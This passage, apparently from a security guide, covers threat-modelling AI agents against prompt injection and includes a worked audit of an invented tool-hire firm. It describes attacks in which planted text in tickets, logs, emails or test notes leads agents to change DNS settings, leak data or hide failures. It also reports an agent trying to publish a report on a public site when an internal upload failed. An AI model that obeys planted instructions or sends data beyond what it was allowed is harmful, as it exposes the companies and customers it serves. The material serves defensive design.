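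The industry publication *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list of the most serious risks, which OWASP (2025) says it developed with more than 100 experts. LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems, turns the list into 41 controls in *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*. MAESTRO is a full threat-modelling method, which Huang presented on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

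A reviewer looking for reader assumptions needs to know who can write to a store and who was meant to read it. The guidance covers the first much better than the second:

| Guidance | Who can write to the store? | Who was meant to read it? |
|---|---|---|
| David C | Yes: the agent's privileges depend on whose text it reads | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Partly: agents should consider how far to trust each source | No |
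| OWASP's list, in LatticeFlow's version | Indirectly: all text is untrusted, whoever wrote it | Not in its controls against hijacked goals |
| MAESTRO, by Huang | Partly: it lists ways an attacker could poison or alter data | No |

#### The UK's advice

David C wrote the post partly because experienced web security staff tend to assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection. Someone who makes that mistake will look for the place where the code fails to separate commands from data, fix it and consider the job done. In a threat model, they might mark the log as safe once the software escapes its line breaks.

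The post offers a better way to judge the damage, which is to assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. This worst-case assumption requires no estimate of how often the model resists attacks. In the Cloudflare case, reviewers would have to consider giving a website visitor a login to the company's DNS settings, which few people would approve. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

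The worst-case test works only once the reviewer knows that an outsider's text can reach the agent. This is obvious for an email assistant, but for an agent that reads test failures, someone first has to trace the text back to a customer.

#### The joint government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An organisation that followed this advice would avoid most of the attacks described in earlier sections, but it would have to give up many of the agents now on sale.

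The agencies recognise that stored text can carry an attack. In their example, an agent monitoring email follows instructions in a phishing message and downloads malware. They also describe the confused deputy problem and warn that the resulting audit logs look legitimate.

Their longer scenarios, however, follow older kinds of attack. In one, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, although they could simply have written a ticket. In another, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. This keeps an agent from altering the log, but Ghostjacking needed only an agent that could read the log and change something else.

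The guidance also gives the model some of the responsibility: agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". Under Biba's rules, software outside the program does the checking, so the program has no such decision to make. The models that Choi and colleagues tested were easy to mislead about who had written a piece of text, so an agent may consider the trust level carefully and still get it wrong. Elsewhere, the agencies want system designers, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, and the same arrangement would suit trust levels.

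They come closest to the idea of a reader assumption when they warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for agents. They don't apply this warning to data stores, where the mechanism is often just a person's judgement.

Their most useful suggestion for finding the missing arrow may be System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which they recommend together with its security version, STPA-Sec. STPA comes from safety engineering, where accidents often happen even though every component works. It starts with a control diagram in which each controller, whether a person or a program, has arrows to the things it can change and receives feedback from them. The team then looks for situations in which a normal action would do harm, and for false feedback that could prompt that action.

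In such a diagram, the analyst is a controller, the DNS records are what the analyst controls, and the log is feedback. The diagram therefore shows the path from the log to the DNS records even before there is an agent. When the company replaces the analyst with an agent, the team has to reconsider whether the new controller will respond sensibly to false feedback. The agencies recommend STPA for agents in general but don't work through a case like this one.

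#### OWASP's list and MAESTRO

OWASP's list sorts ten risks by what happens to the agent: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of a hijacked goal. Ghostjacking would fit at least the first three entries. The list therefore helps a team describe an attack it already has in mind, but offers no obvious starting point if the team has never thought of its firewall log as an input.

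LatticeFlow's first control is broader and treats all natural-language input as untrusted, including emails, calendar entries, retrieved documents and messages from other agents. A company that applied it wouldn't need to know who can write to a data store, or risk overlooking a store because it seemed internal. But if all text is equally suspect, the control gives no reason to protect the agent that reads strangers' tickets before the one that reads the staff handbook.

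This control is harder to check than to state. For agents on Anthropic's managed platform, one of LatticeFlow's tests checks whether the system prompt includes an instruction to treat such input as untrusted. A company can pass by adding a sentence to the prompt, but in the Agentjacking tests, agents with a similar instruction still ran the attacker's command. Another test checks for safeguards on tool-call results, but LatticeFlow notes that it always fails because the platform doesn't support such safeguards.

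Huang designed MAESTRO because older methods, including STRIDE, lack guidance on attacks against AI models and on agents that act unpredictably. A team using MAESTRO divides its system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents interact with users and other agents. The team then lists threats to each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, ranks the threats, plans defences, and monitors the running system.

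Looking across layers makes sense because Ghostjacking connects a log to an agent and the agent to a settings page. The lists of threats are less helpful, because a team could work through all seven layers and still record the ticket queue as a trusted source. The threats in the data layer include poisoned training data, altered data and compromised search pipelines. An ordinary support ticket is none of these, because the customer had permission to write it and nobody altered it afterwards. Huang uses the term "prompt injection" only for attacks in which someone writes prompts to get past a chat agent's safety filters.

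Among the older methods Huang compares, Trike may be more useful here. It begins by listing the people involved, the things worth protecting and the actions each person may take. For a firewall log, a complete list would have to include the visitor, who may add an entry, but it would still leave out what the analyst does after reading the entry.

### Why the intended reader matters

A reviewer looking only for prompt injection would not need to know who was meant to read a data store, because the danger is the same whichever readers its designers expected.

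The intended reader matters more for the protections around the store. If a mailbox depends on someone reading a warning banner, or an approval step depends on someone noticing an odd request, a reviewer has to know what that person was supposed to notice before deciding whether an agent can replace them. Otherwise the company may remove a control without realising it was one.

Overshared files show this most clearly, because the problem arises without an outsider writing anything. In Microsoft's budgeting example, Alex had permission to open the site, so a reviewer using STRIDE's information disclosure category would find a problem only by questioning the permission itself. The access would also satisfy Biba's rules, since a trusted employee is reading trusted data. A note that the budgeting site was meant for the finance team would show the problem at once.

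A data-flow diagram can record reader assumptions with two labels on each data store. One gives the least trusted person who can add text, and the other gives the intended reader and what that reader was expected to do. The team also has to draw every current reader, with arrows to whatever that reader can change. This requires no new method, but someone has to update the diagram whenever the company connects an agent, and the person connecting it may not know the diagram exists.

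### Do these methods find real flaws?

The attacks in the earlier sections are only a weak test of threat-modelling methods, because anyone who already knows about Ghostjacking will find it easily with almost any method, including plain STRIDE. The attacks can still show that a diagram has no place for a particular flaw, as with the firewall log.

Huang reports no test of MAESTRO on a system with known flaws. A fair test would give several teams the same system diagrams, drawn before an agent was added, and a description of the new agent. Some teams would use MAESTRO, some STRIDE and some no method. The researchers would count how many teams found the path from an outsider to a harmful action, and how many raised false alarms about a system with no such path. False alarms matter because a team could find every flaw by marking every store as dangerous, which wouldn't help anyone decide what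 to repair.

The choice of method may not matter yet for many companies. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) describe security teams whose developers have already put agents into production without threat models. Leath and Huang work on MAESTRO and want more people to use it, and their impression comes from conversations, not a survey. If they are right, drawing even a simple diagram would help those companies more than a better method they never use.

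## An audit worked through on one company

To draw a useful diagram, a company has to know which data stores it has, which agents read them, and what the people who set up each store expected a human reader to do. Brackwater Hire, an invented company, will serve as an example. It has 120 employees and rents tools and small machines to builders through its website. An employee auditing it for reader assumptions could take seven steps:

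1. List every data store and every agent.
2. For each store, record the least trusted person who can write to it, the intended reader, and the assumption about what that reader would do.
3. For each agent, record what it reads, what it can change and what it can send out.
4. Trace the text that agents, programs or staff copy from one store to another.
5. Put harmless marker text into the stores and see where it turns up.
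6. Rank the links between stores and agents by the damage an agent could do.
7. Give each store an owner, and decide which events should trigger a new review.

Most of these steps have counterparts in published guidance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, ends with a checklist that includes an inventory of agents, a ranking by potential impact, tests with malicious instructions and a new review after major changes. It also says staff must be able to stop an agent and investigate what it did, which the seven steps leave out. IANS starts with the inputs instead, advising companies to map every external source that can feed text to an agent. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for systems of several agents.

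OpenAI's guide includes the question of which "low-trust inputs" can influence an agent, but not the question of who was meant to read them. Without the second question, the auditor could find every place where a stranger's text reaches an agent and still not know which human check the agent replaced.

### Listing the stores and the agents

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training* reports similar advice from Maneval, a speaker at a 2025 conference of the auditors' association ISACA. Maneval tells companies to begin by writing everything down. At Brackwater, the auditor lists six stores: the firewall log, the website's error tracker, the support tickets, a shared mailbox for customers and suppliers, the engineers' list of issues to fix, and a file share for all staff.

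A real list would be longer. IANS's examples include fraud alerts, vendor bulletins and a mailbox that is easy to forget, the one to which staff forward emails they suspect are hostile.

An agent's own memory is another store. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of agents that remember earlier sessions, describes how an agent may save an outsider's instruction as if it were a standing rule, then follow it in another session, even if the web page or email it came from has been deleted. *MemHarmBench* also separates saving such a rule from acting on it, since an agent may do only the first. Brackwater has switched memory off for all its agents, so the list stays at six.

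For each store, the auditor asks who could add text to it, which may be many more people than normally do. At Brackwater, outsiders can write to the firewall log, the error tracker, the ticket queue and the mailbox. Only engineers and the support agent can add to the issue list, and only staff and the office assistant can save to the file share.

The intended reader is harder to establish, because the people who set up the store probably never wrote down who it was for. It may help to ask its current readers what they would do if a record contained an instruction to change a setting. An engineer who reads the firewall log would probably find the question silly, since nobody follows instructions found in a blocked request. That answer is the reader assumption, and the auditor should write it down before an agent takes over the reading.

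Brackwater has three agents:

| Agent | Who uses it | What it reads | What it can change | What it can send out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Support staff | Support tickets, shared mailbox | Adds entries to the issue list | Replies to customers, using details from customer accounts |
| Operations agent | Engineers | Firewall log, error tracker, issue list | Website, firewall and DNS settings | Nothing directly |
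| Office assistant | All staff | Shared mailbox, file share | Saves summaries to the file share | Requests for images on outside websites, when it displays an answer |

None of these actions needs a person's approval. The manager who bought the office assistant would probably have left its last cell empty, since the assistant can't send email. But the auditor still has to check what happens when an answer appears on the screen, because EchoLeak and GrafanaGhost both used images to send data out.

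The table contains seven reading links, each pairing an agent with a store it reads. Outsiders can write directly to four of the six stores, which account for five of the links. The other two links are the operations agent reading the issue list and the office assistant reading the file share, and both look safe at first because outsiders can't write directly to those stores.

### Tracing text from store to store

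The support agent copies tickets about faults into the issue list so that engineers don't have to open the support system. The office assistant saves summaries of email threads to the file share when staff ask for them. Both practices save time, but they also put outsiders' words into stores that outsiders can't write to directly.

With six stores, the auditor could trace the copies by hand. A larger company can use a breadth-first search, a standard method for finding everything that can be reached from a set of starting points:

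```
exposed = all stores that outsiders can write to directly
queue   = the same stores, in any order

while queue is not empty:
    take the first store, s, out of queue
    for each agent or program, c, that reads s:
        for each store, t, that c writes to:
            if t is not in exposed:
                add t to exposed
                add t to the end of queue
                route[t] = (s, c)

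for each agent, a, and each store, s, that a reads:
    if s is in exposed:
        report the link (a, s)
```

At Brackwater, the queue starts with the firewall log, the error tracker, the tickets and the mailbox. The operations agent reads the first two but writes to no store on the list, so those two add nothing to the queue. The support agent reads the tickets and writes to the issue list, so the issue list joins the queue. The office assistant reads the mailbox and writes to the file share, so the file share joins too. The search then takes these last two stores off the queue, finds no new ones and stops. All six stores and all seven links are exposed.

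The search uses the same logic as Biba's rules, in which a program that reads untrusted text can't produce trusted text. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a current version of these rules for agents, in which labels travel with the data.

To be cautious, the auditor assumes that anything an agent reads could end up in anything it writes, even though many summaries will contain nothing from the attacker. The auditor should ignore a copy only if software limits what the agent can pass on, for example by letting the support agent copy only the ticket number.

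The search also records only the first route it finds to each store. The recorded route to the issue list starts at the tickets, but the support agent also reads the mailbox and could copy text from there. If Brackwater stopped the agent from reading tickets, the issue list would still be exposed to anyone who could send an email, so the auditor has to rerun the search after every repair.

Staff also copy text between stores. But nearly every employee reads and writes several stores, so including every employee would soon mark everything as exposed. The auditor can treat regular copying, such as assembling a weekly report from error messages, as if a program did it, and leave out the occasional pasted sentence.

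#### Why the search stays small

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* warns that tracing untrusted data becomes "almost intractable" when an agent freely chooses its next step, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, similarly notes that an agent may use any combination of its tools, and 20 tools allow more than a million combinations.

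The search avoids this problem because it lists the stores that at least one path can reach, rather than the paths themselves, and adds each store to the queue at most once. NVIDIA's warning still applies to a company that wants to know which of an agent's actions a particular email influenced.

Software can do some of this work. Invariant Labs' toxic flow analysis builds a graph of an agent's tools, marks each tool by how trustworthy and how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then looks for dangerous sequences. The company has put an early version into MCP-scan, which examines the agents and MCP servers installed on a computer. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the method as "a primary technique" for finding unsafe data paths. A scan of one engineer's laptop would find the operations agent's tools but would not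 connect them with a support agent that runs somewhere else.

#### A copy gains its author's standing

Text in the issue list appears under the support agent's name, even when a customer wrote it. If Brackwater had told the operations agent to trust only entries from colleagues, the customer's text would have passed that test.

Something similar happened in Google's public code repository for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents. One agent there commented on proposed code changes. Pillar Security's *I'll Just Call You* reports that it posted from the account of a "collaborator", a user with extensive rights, instead of an ordinary bot account. The repository also had workflows, based on Google's Gemini, that could act on the code. According to an AI Village poster on the same case, these started only for certain authors or trigger phrases. An outsider couldn't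 start them directly but could try to get the first agent to write a comment that started them.

Neither agent looks especially alarming when an inventory lists them separately. The auditor should therefore record whose name each copy appears under and whether its arrival starts anything automatically.

### Testing with harmless markers

The graph is based on what people told the auditor about where text could go, and they may be wrong. To check it, the auditor puts a unique piece of text into each store and looks for copies elsewhere. Because each store has its own text, the auditor can tell where a copy came from. The text should go in by the route an outsider would use, such as the public form.

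A random code is easy to search for, but a summary will probably leave it out. An invented fact is more likely to be kept. The auditor might submit a ticket about a leaking Corvane 12 pump and email the shared mailbox about a generator, neither of which exists. A week later, the pump should be in the issue list, and the generator should be in the file share if anyone has asked the assistant to summarise that email. If the pump is also in the file share, the graph is missing an arrow. If the pump is nowhere, the auditor has learned little, because the support agent may not have selected that ticket for copying.

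*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for a more thorough test. The researchers gave an agent a hostile request, ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only what the agent had stored. They then gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session. They checked separately whether the agent had stored the planted text, whether the new session had loaded it, and whether the text had changed what the agent did.

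The benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. Averaged over five models, the agent stored the text in 77.4% of cases, a later session loaded 86.3% of what was stored, and 64.6% of what it loaded had the intended effect. All three steps succeeded in 41.9% of cases.

The separate figures are more useful than the overall rate. In the shopping cases, Llama 3.1 8B stored the text 96.3% of the time but acted on only 39.6% of what it later loaded. GLM-5.1 stored it 37.0% of the time and acted on every text it loaded. Their overall rates were fairly close, at 28.4% and 34.6%, but a company using Llama would want to know why its agent saved almost everything, while a company using GLM should worry more about what was already in its files.

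Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Planting a false fact worked in 73.6% of cases, changing the agent's actions in 35.5%, and changing its preferences in 6.8%. These rates wouldn't predict Brackwater's. Copying customers' tickets is part of the support agent's job there, so the first stage would probably succeed more often.

The auditor can check the same three stages. An engineer asks the operations agent an ordinary question about open issues and looks in the record of its tool calls to see whether it loaded the pump ticket. The auditor then adds a harmless request to the ticket, such as a request to include a certain word in the answer, to see whether the agent follows it. The auditor should run this last test on a copy of the system, because the real agent can change live settings.

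For the office assistant, the auditor also tests the outbound channel, which requires only an image address on a server that Brackwater owns. If that server logs a request when the assistant displays its answer, the channel is open.

A test in which the agent obeys proves that the link is dangerous. A refusal proves much less. If the agent refused 20 times and the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would still run up to

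1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 17%

An attacker could also adapt the wording, which a test with fixed texts doesn't measure. So the auditor should count a link as exposed if outsiders' text can reach the agent, however well the agent behaves in the last test.

Old records can reveal copies made before the audit. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes software that starts from a suspicious stored item, searches an agent's past logs for the tool call that created or changed it, and connects that earlier session to the current one. In an exploratory test on 45 cases from Xie and colleagues, the software correctly identified the hostile text's entry point more than 85% of the time. It works best when the logs include the model's reasoning before each tool call, which a company may not get from an assistant it rents from a vendor.

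### Ranking the links

All seven links are exposed, so Brackwater can't use exposure alone to decide where to start. NVIDIA found in its own work on agents that most of the risk comes from the agents' tools, which suggests ranking the links by what each agent can do.

A useful measure is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the operations agent, this is changing the DNS records so that the company's email goes to a stranger. The office assistant could leak contracts and personnel files. The support agent could send one customer's details to another.

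The auditor gives these effects scores, E, of 3, 2 and 1. A company with medical records in its customer accounts would probably score the support agent higher. If two links have the same E, the auditor compares D, the number of times an agent has to copy the attacker's text before it reaches the store. Links with a high E come first and, among those, links with a low D:

| Link | E | D | Rank now | Rank if the operations agent can only read |
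|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent reads firewall log | 3 | 0 | 1= | 5= |
| Operations agent reads error tracker | 3 | 0 | 1= | 5= |
| Operations agent reads issue list | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Office assistant reads mailbox | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Office assistant reads file share | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Support agent reads tickets | 1 | 0 | 6= | 3= |
| Support agent reads mailbox | 1 | 0 | 6= | 3= |

The last column shows what happens if Brackwater takes away the operations agent's permission to change settings. The agent's E falls to 0, and its three links move from the top of the list to the bottom. The office assistant's links become the most urgent, although the assistant has not changed.

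All seven links are still exposed, so a manager who tracked only the number of exposed links would see no progress. The operations agent can still mislead the engineer who reads its report. NVIDIA describes misinformation as the main remaining risk when an agent has no sensitive tools. If engineers routinely made every change the agent recommended, the attacker would regain most of the old power through them.

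The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood and reversibility as well as impact. E partly includes reversibility, since an engineer can restore a DNS record but can't recover the email that went to the attacker in the meantime. Likelihood would be useful, but published success rates for attacks on log-reading agents range from 0% to around 90% for the same model, so a column of probabilities would be mostly guesswork. D is a crude substitute, because it only breaks ties between links with the same E. The file share ranks above the ticket queue because the office assistant can do more damage than the support agent. A sensible auditor might swap the two, since an attacker's text would have to survive a summary before it reached the office assistant.

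### The assumption register

The auditor can now complete the register, which has one row for each store. The second column includes writers whose text arrives through an agent:

| Store | Least trusted writer | Intended reader | Reader assumption | Owner | Review the row when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall log | Anyone who can send a web request | Engineers | Text in a blocked request can do no more harm | Head of security | An agent that reads it gains a tool |
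| Error tracker | Anyone with the public key from the website | Website developers | A person will notice a fake report | Head of the website team | The vendor changes what it sends to agents |
| Support tickets | Anyone who fills in the form | Support staff | Staff won't use their access for a stranger | Head of support | The support agent can open more customer records |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Support and accounts staff | An unopened message does nothing | Office manager | The assistant gains a way to save or send data |
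| Issue list | Anyone who submits a ticket or sends an email, through the support agent | Engineers | Every entry comes from a colleague | Head of engineering | Another program starts adding entries |
| File share | Anyone who emails the shared mailbox, through the office assistant | Staff who work with each folder | Nobody finds a file by accident | Head of IT | Someone connects another search tool |

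The last two rows differ most from what Brackwater's staff would have said before the audit. Both stores are internal and only staff have accounts on them, so the entry "anyone who sends an email" would have seemed absurd.

OpenAI recommends an accountable owner for each agent. Brackwater also needs one for each store, who can refuse a new reader. If creating an agent's login to a store requires that owner's agreement, each request for a login triggers the review.

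Agents that already read company data also need continued review. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. For example, if an update lets a read-only connection change records, OpenAI advises companies to block the new function until its owner has reviewed it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can then approve payments.

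### A second pass without an attacker

The search begins with stores that outsiders can write to, so it can't find a case like Alex's budget question, in which nobody planted anything. For that, the auditor goes through the seven links again and compares the people who can question each agent with the intended readers of the text it draws on. A link fails if

someone in users(agent) is not in intended_readers(text)

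Text that an agent has copied keeps the intended readers of the store it came from. Three of Brackwater's seven links fail.

The office assistant reads the shared mailbox through a single account, so all 120 employees can ask about messages meant for support and accounts staff. If a supplier emails to complain about a named driver, any of that driver's colleagues could find out.

The assistant also searches every folder on the file share that is open to all staff. The auditor can test this by logging in as a junior employee and asking ordinary questions about pay, complaints or plans for next year. Its own summaries make matters worse. Under the labelling rule that Microsoft describes, only people who could read all the sources may read a document based on them:

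readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n)

At Brackwater, a summary gets the permissions of the folder where the assistant saves it, so an accounts clerk who asks for a summary of a pay dispute may publish it to the whole company.

The third link is the operations agent reading the issue list. Engineers are supposed to read that list, but the auditor also has to consider what the support agent copies there. A builder's ticket about a faulty saw may include a home address and an account of an injury. Engineers need to know about the saw, but the other details were meant for support staff.

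*AgentRaft* (2026) tests for this kind of leak. It lists the paths by which an agent could carry data from a source to a destination, then writes an ordinary user request for each path. The request names only some of the fields in a record, such as a payment's date and amount, and the test checks whether the agent also sends others, such as the card number. Brackwater's auditor could ask the support agent to report a machine's fault and model number to the engineers, then check what else appears in the issue.

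The earlier ranking doesn't help assess these problems. Making the operations agent read-only moved the issue list to last place, but engineers can still read about the builder's injury.

### What the auditor would miss

The auditor found three agents by asking people, who may not know about others. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Posture Management* states that most enterprises lack a complete inventory of their agents, because developers create some and others arrive with automation tools or as new features in existing software. The paper gives no figure and promotes a kind of product that finds agents, but its explanation is plausible.

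One unapproved agent could invalidate much of the ranking. Suppose a Brackwater developer has connected a coding agent to the error tracker without approval. That agent can run commands on the developer's machine, so the new link would probably rank first once the operations agent becomes read-only. The auditor could look for such agents in each store's records of which programs have logged in, or scan the developers' computers with a tool like MCP-scan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to compare their register of agents with those actually running, and to deny access to any agent that isn't registered. Denying access works even if the auditor never finds the agent, unless the agent uses an employee's own login.

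Employees can also add instructions to a company-approved agent. Thoughtworks reports that its teams have seen risks in "skills", packages that teach an agent to do a task. A malicious skill may seem useful while hiding instructions to send data out. It is part of the agent's setup, so searching the six stores wouldn't reveal it.

Vendors' default settings are harder to notice, because they take effect without anyone at the company doing anything. *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes a case that the security company AppOmni found in ServiceNow's software for help desks and other office work. By default, other agents could discover the agents a customer published there. An attacker could write instructions into a field, wait for a harmless agent to read them, and have that agent pass the work to a more powerful one. Unless the customer changed the setting,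 the agents acted with the privileges of the user who had started the task. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, but updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly.

Brackwater's graph shows only text that agents exchange through stores, so it leaves out direct requests from one agent to another. If an update let the support agent give tasks to the operations agent, a customer's ticket could affect the DNS settings without entering the issue list. The auditor can include direct requests by adding a shared store to the graph for each pair of agents that can talk to each other, but must first know which pairs can.

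The register also goes out of date. Some changes that matter don't involve an agent, such as a manager giving customers access to the issue list so they can follow repairs. Software can compare the recorded permissions with the real ones every night and report any difference to the store's owner. But someone has to go back and ask the engineers whether they still check the operations agent's recommendations, because software can't detect that.

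## Repairs to the store, the agent and the outbound channel

Brackwater's auditor now has a ranked list of links between stores and agents. The company can weaken a link at the store that holds the text, at the agent that reads it, or at the outbound channel where data leaves. An attack that steals data has to get past all three, but an attack that changes a DNS record doesn't need the outbound channel.

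### At the store

Brackwater could restrict who writes to its ticket queue by requiring customers to log in. Anonymous strangers then couldn't plant text there, and the company would know whose account any hostile text came from. But people often contact support because they can't log in, and a builder asking about prices has no account yet. A login also identifies the writer without showing that the text is safe. The attacker in the Supabase demonstration posed as an ordinary customer with an ordinary ticket. Some stores can't require a login at all, such as a firewall log, which has to record requests from unidentified senders.

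Limiting the length of fields is a less disruptive repair. The form in the ForcedLeak attack accepted 42,000 characters, and a limit of 1,000 would have bothered few real customers while leaving an attacker less room for a convincing story. But an attacker may not need much room. In the Cypress experiment, Mikhalev fit several requests to the AI assistant into a delivery note of 407 characters. The application should have cut the note to 40 characters in its order table, but it didn't, so a test failed and the error message quoted the whole note. A company therefore has to enforce the limit when the customer submits the text, not when a page displays it. Shortening the error message instead would make it useless to the engineer fixing the fault.

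Labeling text by its origin would address the copying that exposed Brackwater's issue list. When the support agent copied a ticket into the list, software would mark the text as a customer's, and every later copy would keep that mark. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several systems that label information as trusted or untrusted and track it through an agent's work. Brackwater could use such labels to remove the operations agent's permission to change settings as soon as it opened an issue containing a customer's text.

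The weak point is how text is first labelled. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude that every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned. When an employee pastes a stranger's email into a chat, the stranger's words look like the employee's own. In FIDES, one of the designs, text without a label counts as trusted, so a single forgotten label is enough for an outsider's text to be trusted. Brackwater would do better to treat unlabelled text as an outsider's, although the agent would then refuse some legitimate work.

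### At the agent

#### Fewer tools, and the Cypress test

Taking tools away from an agent limits the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Mikhalev's experiment is good evidence for this because one of the models followed them almost every time.

The agent's job was to read the results of failed website tests and post a summary to the team's chat. The planted note described the failure as a known fault and included requests to leave it out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, call a screenshot tool and a command-line tool, and open the summary with an alert to the whole channel and a link containing data from the run. Mikhalev carried out 55 runs with three open models between November 8 and 29, 2026. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 attempts at the job, and the other two did so in 12 and 9.

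Every attempt failed. The agent had no login to Cypress, the chat program or the servers. It could read the test results only through one narrow interface and could post only once, through a separate program.

However, the limits did not stop the note from spreading. The two more resistant models copied it into nearly every summary, where a colleague or another agent could read it. An agent can also write a summary that hides a failure without using any forbidden tool, unless ordinary software writes the list of failed tests. These results come from one note in a demonstration system, with no attacker looking for gaps in the limits.

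The usual way to take tools away is to make an agent read-only. That would have prevented the DNS change in Ghostjacking, but it leaves every repair to an engineer. Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets the agent can read.

#### Separate sessions

A company that wants its agent to act on tickets can split the job between two sessions. The first reads the ticket and fills in a form with an order number and a category from a fixed list. The second, which has the refund tool, receives only the form, so sentences an attacker wrote in the ticket never enter its context.

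An attacker can still make the first session fill in false values, so software should check that the order belongs to the person who wrote the ticket and that it qualifies for a refund. The split also fails if someone adds a "summary" field to the form, because the attacker's words can then pass through it. Without such a field, unusual tickets won't fit the form, and a person has to handle them.

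#### Human approval

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

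The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees might be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result because it was about to replace most manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if employees caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Many users have also stopped reviewing commands, and 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

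Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about quality rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A company should therefore ask for approval rarely, and about things the reviewer understands. Brackwater could let its operations agent read freely and require an engineer's approval only for changes to DNS records.

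Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write the approval request and show the old and new values. In the false-author attack described earlier, Claude Code told the user that a stranger's package was the one "suggested by maintainer". A careful reviewer who relied on that description would have approved the package.

The automatic check can fail too. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After Anthropic strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

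### At the outbound channel

The program that displays an agent's answers can refuse to load images from outside the company. This closes the channel that EchoLeak and GrafanaGhost used. Users lose little, perhaps a logo or chart. Microsoft's and Grafana's filters misclassified some addresses. A program that displays no images at all in an agent's answers avoids this error because it has no image addresses to classify.

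An agent that needs outside services can be limited to a list of trusted addresses. Such a list failed in ForcedLeak because a domain had expired, and in EchoLeak and SearchLeak because approved sites forwarded requests. Reviewers have to check who owns each domain now and whether the site forwards requests elsewhere. That takes regular work, and a stricter list will sometimes block a service that staff need.

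An agent can leak data without sending it to an outside address. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant wrote the secrets into a ticket that the attacker could open. Brackwater's support agent can leak data the same way through its replies, so the company has to limit what the agent may put in a reply as well as where it may connect.

Controls on outgoing data also help when nobody is attacking. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

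### Meta's Rule of Two

These repairs each have gaps, so a company needs some way to decide which combination is enough. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test based on three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

If each property counts as 1 when the agent has it and 0 when it doesn't, the rule for any one session is

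A + B + C ≤ 2

An agent that needs all three in the same session should not work without a person's approval or some other reliable check. A session here means one context, so clearing the context starts a new one.

Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it covers more than data theft because C includes making changes. An agent that reads a firewall log and redirects a company's email breaks the rule even if it sends no data out.

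Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. Meta describes a way to remove each property:

| Properties left | Change to Email-Bot | What happens to the attack | What the user loses |
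|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never enters the context | Help with mail from strangers |
| A and C | It has no access to private data or sensitive systems | It has nothing valuable to send | Most of its usefulness as an email assistant |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The message to the attacker doesn't go out | Automatic replies to new contacts |

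An agent may also switch configurations during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in its context.

In another example, a travel assistant, Meta suggests that the agent should open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never addresses it has built itself. This would block attacks that leak a secret by adding it to the end of an address, as most of the attacks on Copilot did. It would also prevent the agent from building an address for a search.

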